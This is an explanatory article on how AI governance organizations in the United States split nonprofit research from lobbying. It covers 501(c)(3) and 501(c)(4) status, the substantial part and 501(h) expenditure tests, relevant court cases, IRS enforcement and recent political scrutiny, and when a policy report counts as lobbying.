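# Separating nonprofit research from lobbying in AI governance organizations

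## What are a research charity and a lobbying affiliate, and why would an AI group want both?

In United States tax law, a research charity is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code that studies a subject and publishes its findings. Its donors can deduct their gifts. In exchange, the charity may lobby only within limits and may not take part in election campaigns. A lobbying affiliate is a legally separate nonprofit, usually formed under section 501(c)(4). It may lobby as much as its purpose requires, but its donors get no charitable deduction.

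Some organizations working on AI governance, or how governments and companies should control artificial intelligence, run both a research charity and a lobbying affiliate. The Center for AI Safety (2025) describes itself as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a 501(c)(4). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies, has a sister charity called the Center for Responsible Innovation. Tax law and reputation are two recurring reasons for such pairs, and supporting each one takes different evidence.

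### The two tax categories

Congress reserves 501(c)(3) status for organizations with religious, charitable, scientific, educational and a few other purposes, and restricts their political activity in two ways. Trying to influence legislation may not be a substantial part of their activities, and they may not support or oppose candidates for public office at all. Chung (2025), in the Congressional Research Service report *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, traces the first restriction to 1934 and the second to 1954. The record of the 1934 debate is thin, but senators seem to have disliked tax-deductible gifts paying for lobbying.

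Every 501(c)(3) organization is either a public charity or a private foundation, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) presumes it is a private foundation until it shows otherwise. According to the IRS's *EO operational requirements*, public charities generally get more of their support from the general public or government, while private foundations are typically controlled by a family or small group and get most of their money from a few sources. A public charity can do some lobbying. A large one that chooses to have its lobbying measured by spending can spend up to $1 million a year on it. A private foundation generally owes a 20 percent tax on any money it spends on lobbying.

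A 501(c)(4) organization must work primarily for the common good and general welfare of a community, so lawyers call it a social welfare organization. Lobbying counts as a way of doing that, so a group that only lobbies can qualify. It may also campaign in elections, as long as that is not its main activity. But donors generally cannot deduct their gifts as charitable contributions, though a business can sometimes treat one as a business expense, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*.

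In the table, a large donor is generally someone who gives $5,000 or more in a year.

| | 501(c)(3) public charity | 501(c)(3) private foundation | 501(c)(4) organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Charitable deduction for donors** | Yes | Yes | Generally no |
| **Lobbying** | Within limits | Generally taxed from the first dollar | Unlimited, if it serves the organization's purpose |
| **Election campaigning** | None | None | Allowed, but not as the main activity |
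| **Names of large donors** | Go to the IRS but not to the public | Go to the IRS and to the public | Stay in the organization's own records, which the IRS can ask to see |

The purposes that qualify under the two sections overlap, so many groups could choose either. Chung observes that they generally choose based on whether they need deductible gifts or political freedom more. Forming two organizations avoids the choice, and the Supreme Court described this option in 1983 in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington*. Taxation With Representation had applied for charity status even though lobbying would be a substantial part of its work. When the IRS refused, the group argued that the refusal violated its freedom of speech. The Court disagreed because Congress had left the group free to speak and had only declined to subsidize the speech through the tax system. It noted that the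 group could lobby as a 501(c)(4) and collect deductible gifts for its other work through a separate 501(c)(3).

A charity that loses its status for lobbying too much cannot then qualify for 501(c)(4) status, unless it is a church or a related body. A research group that expects to lobby heavily therefore has reason to set up its lobbying affiliate early.

### Research, advocacy, lobbying and campaigning

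Most of what an AI policy group does in a normal week is probably not lobbying under the tax rules, which define the term more narrowly than people often use it.

Research means gathering evidence and drawing conclusions from it. The Center for Responsible Innovation falls mainly in this category, since its stated work includes policy research and educational programs for policymakers. A charity can spend its whole budget on such work.

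General advocacy promotes a view about an issue without supporting or opposing a particular bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund lists "compute security", or protecting the computing hardware that AI systems need, among its priorities. A speech urging federal officials to take that problem seriously would be general advocacy. The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), but a charity could give a similar speech because charities may take positions on policy issues. The Center for Responsible Innovation counts "issue promotion" as part of its work.

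For tax purposes, lobbying means trying to influence specific legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation does this work itself and keeps it out of its sister charity. The Action Fund has also taken sides on a bill. The watchdog site InfluenceWatch quotes a press release in which Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, thanked the California senators who supported a bill setting legal standards for AI companies. A press release is a borderline case because the rules depend on whom a message addresses and what it asks them to do. If Calvin had praised the bill to a senator's aide before the vote, that would clearly have been lobbying.

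Election campaigning supports or opposes a candidate. Much of the money for it moves through political action committees (PACs). According to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024), a PAC raises money in limited amounts to influence elections and may give some of it to candidates, while a super PAC may accept unlimited sums but may spend them only independently of candidates and parties.

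The largest AI example so far is the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favors light AI regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a New York AI safety law. A rival network, Public First, spent about $15 million backing Bores, who lost (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

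A charity that spent any money on an election campaign would have put its tax exemption at risk, but a 501(c)(4) can take part. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), gave at least $5.5 million to super PACs while its own donors stayed anonymous, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Super PACs have to publish their donors' names, but when a nonprofit is the donor, voters may find only the nonprofit's name.

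Some donors try to keep their money out of elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that the AI company Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that none of it go to elections. Such a condition applies only to that donor's gift, so the organization can still campaign with other money, and observers who dislike the campaigning are unlikely to trace which dollars paid for it.

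### Honest brokers and issue advocates

Tax law classifies organizations by what they do and what they spend, while Roger Pielke, a science policy scholar, classifies experts by what they offer the person they advise. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a chapter of *The Honest Broker*, Pielke (2007) argued that experts have real choices about how to take part in politics, and that those choices have consequences for both science and policy.

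The two roles that matter here are the issue advocate and the honest broker. An issue advocate tries to narrow the range of choice, often to one preferred outcome. An honest broker tries to clarify that range, and sometimes to widen it, and leaves the decision to someone else. In a later essay with the same title as the chapter, Pielke gives travel websites as an example of honest brokers, because they list the trips a customer could take without recommending any of them.

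Pielke calls advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which experts present a campaign for one outcome as if it were only science. An AI think tank would be doing this if it settled on a licensing law it wanted, published a study framed to leave licensing as the only sensible answer, and described the study as a neutral review. This would still be compatible with charity status, so long as the think tank stayed within the lobbying rules.

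A charity is not necessarily an honest broker, since a 501(c)(3) may argue hard for a policy. Giving up lobbying would not be enough for most research groups to meet Pielke's standard either, because any single expert has biases and sees only part of an issue. Pielke recommends leaving honest brokering to committees, ideally authoritative ones with good connections to policymakers. A small charity whose researchers all hold similar views on AI risk would fall short of that even if none of them ever spoke to a legislator.

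The separation between research and lobbying matters to legislative aides, who advise members of Congress on many subjects. The Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress* draws on views that Harvard researchers gathered in 2019 from more than 140 people, including current and former congressional staff. Many current staff said that the best information they received on science and technology laid out options. The researchers also found that members of Congress seldom use material from nonprofits whose policy positions they reject. An aide who relies on an advocate's brief therefore risks having half the committee ignore it.

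The same report describes the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional research agency built on the honest broker's model. It produced about 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. Its staff assessed the consequences of different policies but never made explicit recommendations. In 1982 they reported that synthetic fuels were a less certain way to cut oil imports than other options, and Congress went on to cut more than $60 billion from a proposed synthetic fuel program. The case is good evidence that a research group can influence policy without advocacy, but weaker evidence that neutrality protects the group, because some members of Congress regarded the office as partisan from its early days and Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

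Congressional staff do seem to want neutral expertise. The Brennan Center cites a 2016 survey in which 81 percent of senior congressional staff called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise "very important," but only 24 percent were "very satisfied" with what they had. The shortage may have eased since. The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024) reports that the share of senior staff who were very satisfied with the expertise available inside Congress rose 20 points between 2022 and 2023.

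In *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking*, Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024) found that congressional staff use science more often to support a position their office already holds than to form a new one. Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, a summary of the same research, reports the split among staff as 73 percent to 19 percent. These staff worked on energy, natural resources and science, where party positions are unusually fixed, so offices still making up their minds about AI might behave differently. Even so, an aide who wants support for a settled position has less use for a balanced list of options than the Harvard interviews suggest.

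That aide may still want a source that looks impartial. In the Faunalytics summary, 71 percent of staff named perceived bias in their sources as an obstacle when defending an existing position, and 76 percent when developing a new one. The figures are close, plausibly because the other side can easily dismiss a brief from a known advocate, which makes it of little use for defending a position as well as for forming one.

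An organization can advocate openly and still keep its audience. In a poll of congressional and federal staff reported in The Social Media Monthly's *Congressional Staff Love To Tweet*, about 80 percent called trade associations, which openly represent their members, a trusted source of information. The figure was 79 percent for think tanks and 90 percent for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

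### The legal claim and the reputational claim

Supporters of paired organizations can argue that moving lobbying into a 501(c)(4) keeps the charity within the law. They can also argue that it keeps the charity's analysts credible with people who would discount a lobbying group's work.

Americans for Responsible Innovation gives two reasons for the division in its published Q&A about its sister charity. The legal reason is that a 501(c)(3) faces restrictions on lobbying. The group also writes that the division lets each organization "more effectively engage different audiences". This assumes that some audiences will receive the charity differently from the lobbyists, though it is a milder claim than a promise of neutrality.

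A research charity can be legally separate from its lobbying affiliate without appearing independent of it. The IRS looks at which organization carried out an activity and who paid for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation can answer both questions because it and its sister organization may share resources under a formal agreement, and each uses its donations only for its own work. Legislative aides and reporters will rarely see that agreement, but they will see similar names, an acknowledged sister organization and perhaps the same conclusion in the charity's report and a lobbyist's handout.

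The rules even permit some of the ties a skeptic would notice first. Chung cites a 2008 memorandum in which the IRS indicated that it would not pursue cases over a link from a charity's website to the home page of a related 501(c)(4). A charity's director may also campaign for a candidate in a private capacity, and others may mention the director's job, as long as nobody implies that the charity shares the view. That distinction can satisfy an auditor, but a legislator whose opponent the director supported may not accept it.

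The Court in *Regan* treated the lobbying limit as a decision about subsidy. Congress did not write these rules to certify neutrality, and a charity that complies has shown only that it used deductible money for permitted purposes. The word "nonpartisan" can also mislead. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund can consistently call itself a "nonpartisan advocacy organization" because a group can decline to side with either party and still want particular policies enacted.

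Conversely, a respected institute could exceed its lobbying limit for years without its readers noticing or losing trust in it.

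## How much may a research charity lobby, and what happens if it goes too far?

A research charity can work under either of two lobbying limits. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of its activities, and neither Congress nor the IRS has ever said how much that is. It can instead file a one-page form to get a dollar limit, which rises with its budget up to $1 million. Under that limit, a charity that spends $3 million a year may spend $300,000 of it on lobbying, while one that spends $50 million may spend only $1 million, or 2 percent. Churches and private foundations cannot choose the dollar limit.

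### The substantial part test

Before 1934 no federal statute limited lobbying by charities. Under a 1919 Treasury regulation, however, groups that spread "controversial or partisan propaganda" did not count as educational, and donors who lost their deductions as a result sometimes sued. The most influential of these cases was *Slee v. Commissioner* (1930). It concerned the American Birth Control League, which gave married women free medical care and also pressed legislators to repeal laws against birth control. Judge Learned Hand thought it irrelevant that the cause was controversial, but held that political agitation should not be publicly subsidized. He made an exception for lobbying that merely helped a charity do its main work, such as scientists' lobbying to exempt their instruments from import duties. The donor lost because nothing showed that the League's lobbying was confined to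 removing legal obstacles to its medical work.

Hand's test depended on the purpose of the lobbying, but the statute Congress later passed in 1934 depends on the amount, as Kindell and Reilly point out in *Lobbying Issues*, a chapter of an IRS training manual. A charity may therefore lobby a little on almost anything connected with its mission, but it may not lobby a lot, even for an admirable law.

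The people who worked on the wording seem to have been unhappy with it. According to *Nonprofit Legislative Speech* (Manny, 2012), the Senate Finance Committee first approved a motion to end deductions for gifts to any organization that tried to influence legislation. The words "substantial part" were in the text by the time it reached the Senate floor, and the surviving record does not explain them. Senator David Reed, the provision's apparent sponsor, complained that it went much further than the committee had intended. He wanted to stop "selfish" gifts that advanced the giver's own interests, and particularly had in mind the National Economy League, which was campaigning against the veterans' benefits he supported. Reed told the Senate that the drafters had been given an impossible task, but Congress still passed the provision.

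Courts have since decided only a handful of cases under it, and they have measured different things. In 1960 the Court of Claims, which heard suits against the federal government, considered a case about the League of Women Voters. It counted the time members spent studying and discussing public issues before they adopted a position, as well as the time they spent lobbying for it. If an AI think tank studied chip export controls for six months and then lobbied for a bill on them for a week, a court using the same reasoning might count much of the six months as lobbying.

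The Tenth Circuit's *Christian Echoes National Ministry, Inc. v. United States of America* (1972) is the clearest example of a charity that lost its tax-exempt status. Christian Echoes was an anti-communist ministry in Oklahoma with income of up to about $1 million a year. Its founder, Billy James Hargis, testified that he had never lobbied in Washington or backed a bill. The judges listed 22 appeals in the ministry's publications, such as urging readers to write to Congress in support of school prayer or to help abolish the federal income tax. They held that these appeals were attempts to influence legislation even when they mentioned no specific bill. They also refused to apply a percentage test, saying it would obscure how the lobbying related to the organization's aims and circumstances. But the ministry had also broken the ban on campaigning by attacking candidates for office, so the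 case is weak evidence of how much lobbying alone would have made it lose its exemption.

Two years later, in *Haswell v. United States*, the Court of Claims did look at percentages. A donor had given money to a group that defended passenger trains and used a Washington firm as its lobbyist. Lobbying made up between 16.6 and 20.5 percent of the group's spending, depending on the year and the counting method. The court called this a strong sign that the group was no longer charitable in purpose, but added that spending was only one measure.

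An organization can also fail to qualify as a charity even if it lobbies little. Treasury regulations treat it as an "action organization", which cannot be a 501(c)(3), if its main objective can be achieved only through legislation and it campaigns for that objective. Kindell and Reilly describe a 1962 ruling on a group that promoted a doctrine that could take effect only through legislation. Some of the group's research would have qualified as educational on its own, but the IRS denied it charity status because it advocated the doctrine as well as teaching it. An institute founded to win a licensing law for AI developers would run the same risk. An institute that studies many ways to govern AI and occasionally backs a bill would be much safer.

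### Where the 5 percent figure comes from

A common rule of thumb is that a charity is safe if lobbying makes up no more than 5 percent of its activities. The figure comes from the Sixth Circuit's *Seasongood v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1955), whose facts make it a poor basis for a general rule.

Murray Seasongood, a former mayor of Cincinnati, and his wife had deducted their gifts to the Hamilton County Good Government League, which spent only $2,534.90 in 1948. The League ran a public discussion forum, handed out literature on rodent control and encouraged people to vote. It also endorsed candidates and took sides on legislation. The Tax Court decided that this political work was a substantial part of the League's activities. Seasongood, who had been the League's president for over a decade, was the only witness. He testified that the political work took less than 5 percent of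 the League's "time and effort". The government failed to undermine this estimate, and the Sixth Circuit ruled for the couple.

The 5 percent figure is one interested witness's estimate, mostly of volunteers' unpaid work. The judges found that this much political activity was not substantial for this organization, but they did not say that 5 percent is always safe or that 6 percent would have been substantial. At one point Manny instead describes the figure as a share of the League's expenditures, although the work cost the League little or nothing.

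The IRS considered adopting a percentage, but its lawyers advised against it in a 1975 memorandum. They wrote that a charity's budget was only one kind of evidence, and that examiners should also consider how much time volunteers gave, how much the charity publicized its lobbying, and whether the lobbying was continuous or occasional. They thought 10 percent would be "unjustifiably high" even as a trigger for a closer audit.

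Kindell and Reilly nevertheless find some guidance in the cases, reporting that people often treat 5 percent as a safe harbor and that lobbying above the 16 to 20 percent range in *Haswell* generally counts as substantial. However, their chapter appeared in the IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Instruction Program for FY 1997* (1996), a manual whose cover warns readers not to cite its contents as authority for a technical position. The law firm Venable writes in *Lobbying* (Political Law Briefing, 2026) that the IRS still has no threshold. Keeping lobbying below 5 percent is probably sensible, but it gives a charity no legal guarantee.

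### The expenditure test

By the 1970s, charities and many members of Congress wanted a clearer standard. The Joint Committee on Taxation, whose explanation Kindell and Reilly reproduce, reported that many people thought the vague standard encouraged selective enforcement. It also noted that the only penalty was loss of exemption, which could be disastrous for some charities but a minor inconvenience for others. Organizations that had already built up large endowments could split into a charity and a lobbying group, so the threat hardly affected them.

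Paired organizations were thus a familiar way around the limit half a century ago, and Congress thought they gave wealthy groups an advantage over small ones. Legislators were also worried about businesses, which had been able to deduct the cost of direct lobbying since 1962 (they no longer can). Supporters of reform argued that charities should have equal access to Congress.

Congress considered nine proposals over six years before agreeing on a formula for how much charities may lobby. A 1972 bill would have let every charity spend 20 percent of its budget on lobbying, with no more than 5 percent going to grassroots lobbying, which means appeals to the public to act on a bill. The Treasury objected that this would allow at least $1.5 billion of grassroots lobbying and feared that charities would build up "slush funds". The sponsors responded with a scale on which the permitted percentage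 falls as the budget grows. Manny reviewed the legislative history, found no explanation for the numbers Congress enacted in 1976, and concluded that the falling scale owed more to compromise than to any wish to restrict lobbying.

A public charity opts in under section 501(h) of the tax code by filing Form 5768 at any time during the tax year. The choice stays in force until the charity revokes it, and a revocation takes effect the following year. Section 4911 then sets the allowance. It depends on the charity's exempt-purpose spending, which is roughly what it spends on its mission in a year. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the scale:

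| Exempt-purpose spending in the year | Lobbying allowance |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20 percent of spending |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15 percent of the amount over $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10 percent of the amount over $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000 plus 5 percent of the amount over $1.5 million |
| Over $17 million | $1 million |

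No more than a quarter of the allowance may go to grassroots lobbying.

An AI research charity that spends $3 million a year may spend up to $300,000 of it on lobbying. This allowance consists of $100,000 for the first $500,000 of spending, $75,000 for the next $500,000, $50,000 for the $500,000 after that, and 5 percent of the remaining $1.5 million, or $75,000. The allowance reaches its maximum of $1 million when a charity spends $17 million a year.

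| Exempt-purpose spending | Lobbying allowance | Share of spending | Grassroots limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $300,000 | 10 percent | $75,000 |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9 percent | $250,000 |
| $50 million | $1 million | 2 percent | $250,000 |

An allowance of $300,000 would probably pay for a full-time lobbyist and some support. The limit alone does not force a research group of that size to set up a lobbying affiliate, though it may want one for other reasons. A $50 million group has a much stronger legal reason to set one up.

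A large charity cannot avoid the cap by splitting into several charities, because charities under common control generally share a single allowance. The cap does not apply to a 501(c)(4) affiliate.

The dollar amounts in the scale have not changed since 1976, while US consumer prices have risen more than fivefold. Adjusted for inflation, the cap would now be over $5 million, and only charities spending more than $85 million a year would reach it. The $50 million charity would have an allowance of more than $3 million. Inflation has also reduced the real value of smaller groups' allowances, because more of their spending now falls in brackets with lower percentages. If the brackets had risen with prices, the $3 million charity's allowance would be nearly twice as large.

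Two accounting rules affect how much lobbying a charity's allowance covers. According to Political Law Briefing, the cost of a lobbying communication includes research, preparation and a share of the charity's overhead. A policy analyst's salary can therefore use up some of the allowance even if the analyst never meets a legislator. The Treasury's 1990 regulations, as reprinted in Tax Notes, put no limit on lobbying that costs the charity nothing, such as the work of genuine volunteers whose expenses it does not pay. If twenty computer science professors visited Congress for an AI charity at their own expense, the visits themselves would use none of its allowance, although an examiner could count the professors' time under the substantial part test.

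Manny argues that a charity which lobbies cheaply, mostly through its website and email, can do an almost unlimited amount under the expenditure test. That is plausible for an organization with a large and enthusiastic following, but less so for a research group that depends on salaried experts for its influence, because it has to count the cost of the time they spend lobbying.

### What a charity pays for exceeding the limit

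A charity that has made the election and overspends in a single year owes a 25 percent tax on the excess. If the $3 million charity spent $400,000 on lobbying, it would be $100,000 over its allowance and would owe $25,000.

The grassroots limit applies separately. Suppose the same charity spent $200,000 on lobbying, including $115,000 on advertisements asking the public to call their senators about an AI bill. It would be within its total limit but $40,000 over its grassroots limit, so it would owe $10,000 in tax. A charity that exceeds both limits pays tax only on the larger excess.

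The charity loses its exemption only if its lobbying "normally" exceeds 150 percent of either limit, measured over four years. With a steady budget of $3 million, its allowances over four years total $1.2 million, and it would risk its exemption if it spent more than $1.8 million on lobbying in that time. It could in principle spend $450,000 every year, pay $37,500 in annual tax and remain a charity. Few boards would plan to do this, since they would have to explain the tax to donors, but the rule makes it unlikely that a charity would lose its exemption over one expensive legislative fight. If it does lose its exemption this way, all its income for the four-year period can become taxable, according to the IRS.

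Charities that have not made the election face a harsher penalty. They pay no tax for slightly exceeding the limit, but they can lose their exemption after a single year of substantial lobbying. Section 4912 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Tax on disqualifying lobbying expenditures of certain organizations*, then imposes a 5 percent tax on everything they spent on lobbying in the year they lost the exemption. Managers can owe another 5 percent if they agreed to the spending willfully and without reasonable cause, knowing it would probably end the charity's exemption. An institute that lost its exemption in a year when it spent $2 million on lobbying would owe $100,000, and the managers responsible could owe another $100,000.

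Congress added section 4912 in 1987, after hearings prompted by the National Endowment for the Preservation of Liberty. That charity had reportedly received money from the Iran-Contra arms sales and had campaigned for aid to the Nicaraguan Contras. The House committee worried that a charity could spend all its deductible gifts on lobbying and close before it was audited, so revoking its exemption would achieve nothing.

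### Why a large research group might decline the election

For a small or medium-sized charity that lobbies, the election is usually the better choice, and Manny reports that commentators overwhelmingly recommend it. The charity gets a definite spending limit it can budget for, a lighter penalty for exceeding it, and much clearer definitions of lobbying. The definitions may matter most to a research group, because they exclude some kinds of policy analysis.

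The expenditure test's $1 million cap is a difficulty for large groups. An institute can compare the two tests directly if its lawyers are willing to rely on the 5 percent rule of thumb. Up to $20 million in annual spending, the expenditure test allows at least as much lobbying as 5 percent of the budget would. Above that, 5 percent of the budget exceeds the cap, and the substantial part test looks more generous.

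Suppose an institute spends $50 million a year and wants to put $2 million of that, or 4 percent, into lobbying. With the election, it would be $1 million over its limit and owe $250,000 a year in tax, and it would lose its exemption if it kept spending at that level. Without the election, it would owe nothing, and 4 percent is below any share that a court has called substantial. But the institute would be relying on an uncertain standard, and an examiner could also count its volunteers, its publicity and the research behind its positions. Some boards will accept that risk so they can spend more on lobbying.

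A third option is to keep the election and pay for the additional lobbying through a 501(c)(4) affiliate. This removes the uncertainty, but the affiliate has to raise the money through gifts that donors can't deduct.

Few charities of any size make the election. Manny cites an estimate of 1 percent of eligible charities in 1989 and a count of 12,795 charities, still under 2 percent, in the fall of 2009. One scholar had predicted that numbers would rise once the Treasury finished its detailed regulations in 1990, but they barely did. Manny blames the complexity of the rules, but much of the low rate may simply reflect charities that never lobby, such as a food bank or a museum, and so have no reason to file the form. The low rate is therefore weak evidence about what policy research groups do.

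### How often the IRS enforces the limits

Marquez (2026), in *IRS Investigations of Nonprofits*, an explainer for the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, describes audits and criminal investigations of nonprofits as relatively uncommon. The IRS may begin with a compliance check, a review of forms the nonprofit has already filed. If something looks wrong, it can open an audit, examine the organization's books and question its staff. Breaking the lobbying limits can lead to an audit, after which the IRS can revoke the organization's exemption or reclassify it as a private foundation, which would expose all its lobbying to tax.

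There are few court rulings either. Manny reported in 2012 that no court had considered a claim under the substantial part test since *Haswell*. Some charities may still exceed the limit unnoticed, and others may settle with the IRS before a case reaches a judge. A House subcommittee that looked into the matter in 1987 suspected that the rules "fail to deter abusers, but do deter nonabusers", as three IRS lawyers put it in their summary of its findings.

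When the IRS does act, the process can take a decade. It began to re-examine Christian Echoes in 1962. The examining agents recommended no change, but the national office disagreed, and the IRS revoked the exemption in 1966. The appeals court upheld the decision at the end of 1972. A charity in that position could spend years under suspicion and pay lawyers throughout, whatever the result.

The IRS may be getting more active. In June, Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS gives tax-exempt groups closer scrutiny* that its officials were working to raise compliance among tax-exempt groups with help from whistleblowers.

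### Political scrutiny since 2024

People have long accused the IRS of picking its targets for political reasons. A trial judge accepted such a complaint from Christian Echoes, but the appeals court reversed the ruling. In 2013 the IRS's handling of applications from conservative groups became a national controversy. Since 2024 House Republicans have accused the agency of ignoring lobbying by activist charities, and critics of the Trump administration have accused the administration of preparing to use the tax rules against its opponents.

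James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, opened an inquiry into campaigning and lobbying by 501(c)(3) organizations on February 14, 2024. He wrote to the IRS commissioner with concerns that the agency was holding back enforcement against activist groups. According to the committee's *Comer Continues to Investigate Violations of Political Lobbying Restrictions* (2026), he extended the inquiry on June 11, 2026, to the State Democracy Defenders Fund, a charity that has opposed many Trump administration policies.

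In its letter to the fund, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited *Haswell* and the substantial part test, and asked for the fund's policies on lobbying. But its main concern was whether the fund had used its charitable status to help private financial interests. It asked for the fund's rules on gifts from donors with a stake in its advocacy, and for its communications about a list of companies, unions and people that included Paramount, Warner Bros. Discovery and Apple. The committee raised the possibility of a "pay-to-play" arrangement but did not find that one existed. Congress cannot revoke an exemption, though it can demand documents and press the IRS to act. An AI policy charity whose donors own shares in AI companies could face similar questions even if its lobbying were well below the legal limit.

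The second dispute began on August 27, 2026, when the *New York Post* reported that Treasury officials were reviewing the tax-exempt status of several left-leaning organizations, including the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. Reportedly, people close to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were drawing up a "blueprint" for revocations, and officials hoped to finish much of the work before the November midterm elections. The details come from a letter of protest to Bessent and the head of the IRS, dated September 2 and published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026).

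The letter's main legal objection is based on section 7217 of the tax code, which makes it a crime for senior executive branch officials to ask the IRS, directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, and a willful violation can bring up to five years in prison. The signers also argued that whether a charity complies with the law cannot depend on the date of an election.

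Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the officials did. Section 7217 covers requests about particular taxpayers, so officials would probably break it by giving the IRS a list of named organizations, but probably not by telling it to enforce the lobbying limits more strictly against all charities. The law also exempts some written requests that the Treasury secretary makes when a change in tax policy takes effect, and the signers asked Bessent to produce any request that relied on this exception. They said their concerns applied if the newspaper's account was accurate. They also noted that the head of the IRS, Frank Bisignano, had testified earlier in the year that the agency had never acted on the president's public criticism of his opponents.

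The letter links the reported plan to presidential directives on domestic terrorism and political violence. Careful lobbying records would do little to protect a charity that drew attention for those reasons, though poor records would give an examiner another issue to pursue.

Neither the House committee's letter nor the Senate letter lists an AI governance group as a target. This does not show that the IRS has left such groups alone, because the *Post*'s list was partial and federal law keeps audit files confidential.

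## When does a policy report count as lobbying?

A charity can publish a report in which it urges Congress to pass a particular bill without lobbying under the tax rules. Whether the report counts as lobbying depends on who receives it, how fairly the charity presents the evidence and whether the charity tells readers to contact legislators. It can also depend on what another organization does with the report months later.

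The detailed definitions are in Treasury Regulation 56.4911-2 (eCFR, *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*). They apply to public charities that make the 501(h) election. The IRS published a first draft in 1986. According to Kindell and Reilly, charities and their members sent more than ten thousand letters asking the IRS and Congress to withdraw it, and sixteen members of the Senate Finance Committee made the same request. Much of the anger was about the definition of grassroots lobbying. The IRS rewrote the draft and finished the rules in 1990, and Manny describes the final definitions as generous.

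Suppose a charity that has made the election spends $3 million a year. It may spend up to $300,000 on lobbying, including up to $75,000 on grassroots lobbying. It spends $120,000 on a report about testing requirements for frontier models, the most capable AI models. A bill in the Senate would require an outside laboratory to test each of these models for dangerous abilities before release. The report compares the bill with voluntary testing and with testing by a government agency. It describes the bill's costs and the evidence against it, and concludes that Congress should pass the bill.

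### Direct lobbying

A message is direct lobbying if it goes to a legislator or a legislative employee, refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. A message to another official who may help shape legislation can also count, but only if its principal purpose is to influence the legislation.

"Legislation" covers bills, resolutions and other items that a legislative body votes on, at any level of government. It includes Senate votes on the president's nominees. A treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation once the president's representative begins negotiating with the other countries, so an AI charity that urged senators to back a treaty on frontier models could be lobbying long before the treaty had a final text. In a referendum, the voters count as the legislators, so an advertisement telling them how to vote is direct lobbying.

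"Specific legislation" includes any specific proposal that the charity supports or opposes, even if no one has introduced a bill. In one of the regulation's examples, a newsletter makes a specific proposal by praising another state's law and urging readers to ask their own legislators for the same thing. A charity in Ohio that asked state senators to copy New York's RAISE Act would also be making a specific proposal.

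Researchers have more freedom because a report must express a view on legislation to count as lobbying. A group is not lobbying when it gives a legislator a paper on a state's environmental problems, as long as the paper takes no position on any bill or proposal. If the testing report described the weaknesses of current tests and did not mention the bill, the charity could give it to every senator without needing an exception.

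But the report endorses the bill, so emailing it to a Senate office meets every condition for direct lobbying. The charity has to rely on an exception for research, which is much broader than its name suggests.

That exception would not cover turning the report into bill text. Suppose a senator's aide asks for stronger language, and two analysts spend $15,000 worth of time drafting an amendment. The draft is a specific proposal that the charity supports, and it doesn't discuss the evidence. The $15,000 is direct lobbying spending, and under Tax Notes' *Records of lobbying and grass roots expenditures* the charity must record the analysts' pay for that work. Kindell and Reilly cite a 1968 ruling in which the IRS held that an organization had gone beyond research when it drafted legislation and presented petitions for it.

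The original $120,000 would probably remain outside the lobbying total. The regulation gives a similar example of an organization that wrote safety standards for electrical wiring. Electricians used the standards widely, several states made them mandatory, and the organization sometimes lobbied for these mandates. Only the cost of the lobbying counted, because the organization had written the standards mainly to promote public safety.

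### Grassroots lobbying

A message to the public must also refer to specific legislation and reflect a view on it, but it is grassroots lobbying only if it encourages people to act. It can do this in four ways:

- telling readers to contact a legislator, or another official who helps to shape legislation
- giving a legislator's address, telephone number or similar details
- providing a petition, postcard or similar material to send
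- identifying legislators who will vote on the bill as opponents, as undecided, as the reader's own representatives or as members of the committee considering it.

A report can say "Congress should pass this bill" without encouraging readers to act on it. In one of the regulation's examples, a newsletter article praises a pending bill and recommends its enactment, but it is not grassroots lobbying because it doesn't encourage readers to do anything about the bill. A pamphlet that supports a bill and lists the members of the relevant committee is grassroots lobbying, even if it never suggests writing to them. Naming the bill's main sponsor to identify the bill doesn't count as encouraging action.

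The testing report endorses the bill but contains no call to action, so publishing it on the charity's website is not grassroots lobbying. This would be true even if the report were badly one-sided. Manny observes that charities can easily keep a message outside the definition by leaving out one of its elements.

Paid advertising is riskier because the IRS may presume that an advertisement is grassroots lobbying, even without a call to action, if it appears in the mass media within two weeks before a vote on a highly publicized bill. The presumption applies only if the advertisement reflects a view on the bill's general subject and either mentions the bill or encourages people to contact legislators about the subject. A charity can rebut the presumption by showing that it regularly runs such advertisements or that the timing had nothing to do with the vote. A charity that bought a newspaper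 page to summarize its testing report a week before a highly publicized Senate vote might have trouble showing either.

### What falls outside the definitions

Agencies, courts and the president are not legislative bodies, so trying to influence a regulation or an executive order is generally not lobbying for tax purposes. For example, if the Commerce Department proposed a rule on testing frontier models, a charity could file its report as a comment, with a letter demanding stricter tests than the department wants, and neither would count as lobbying.

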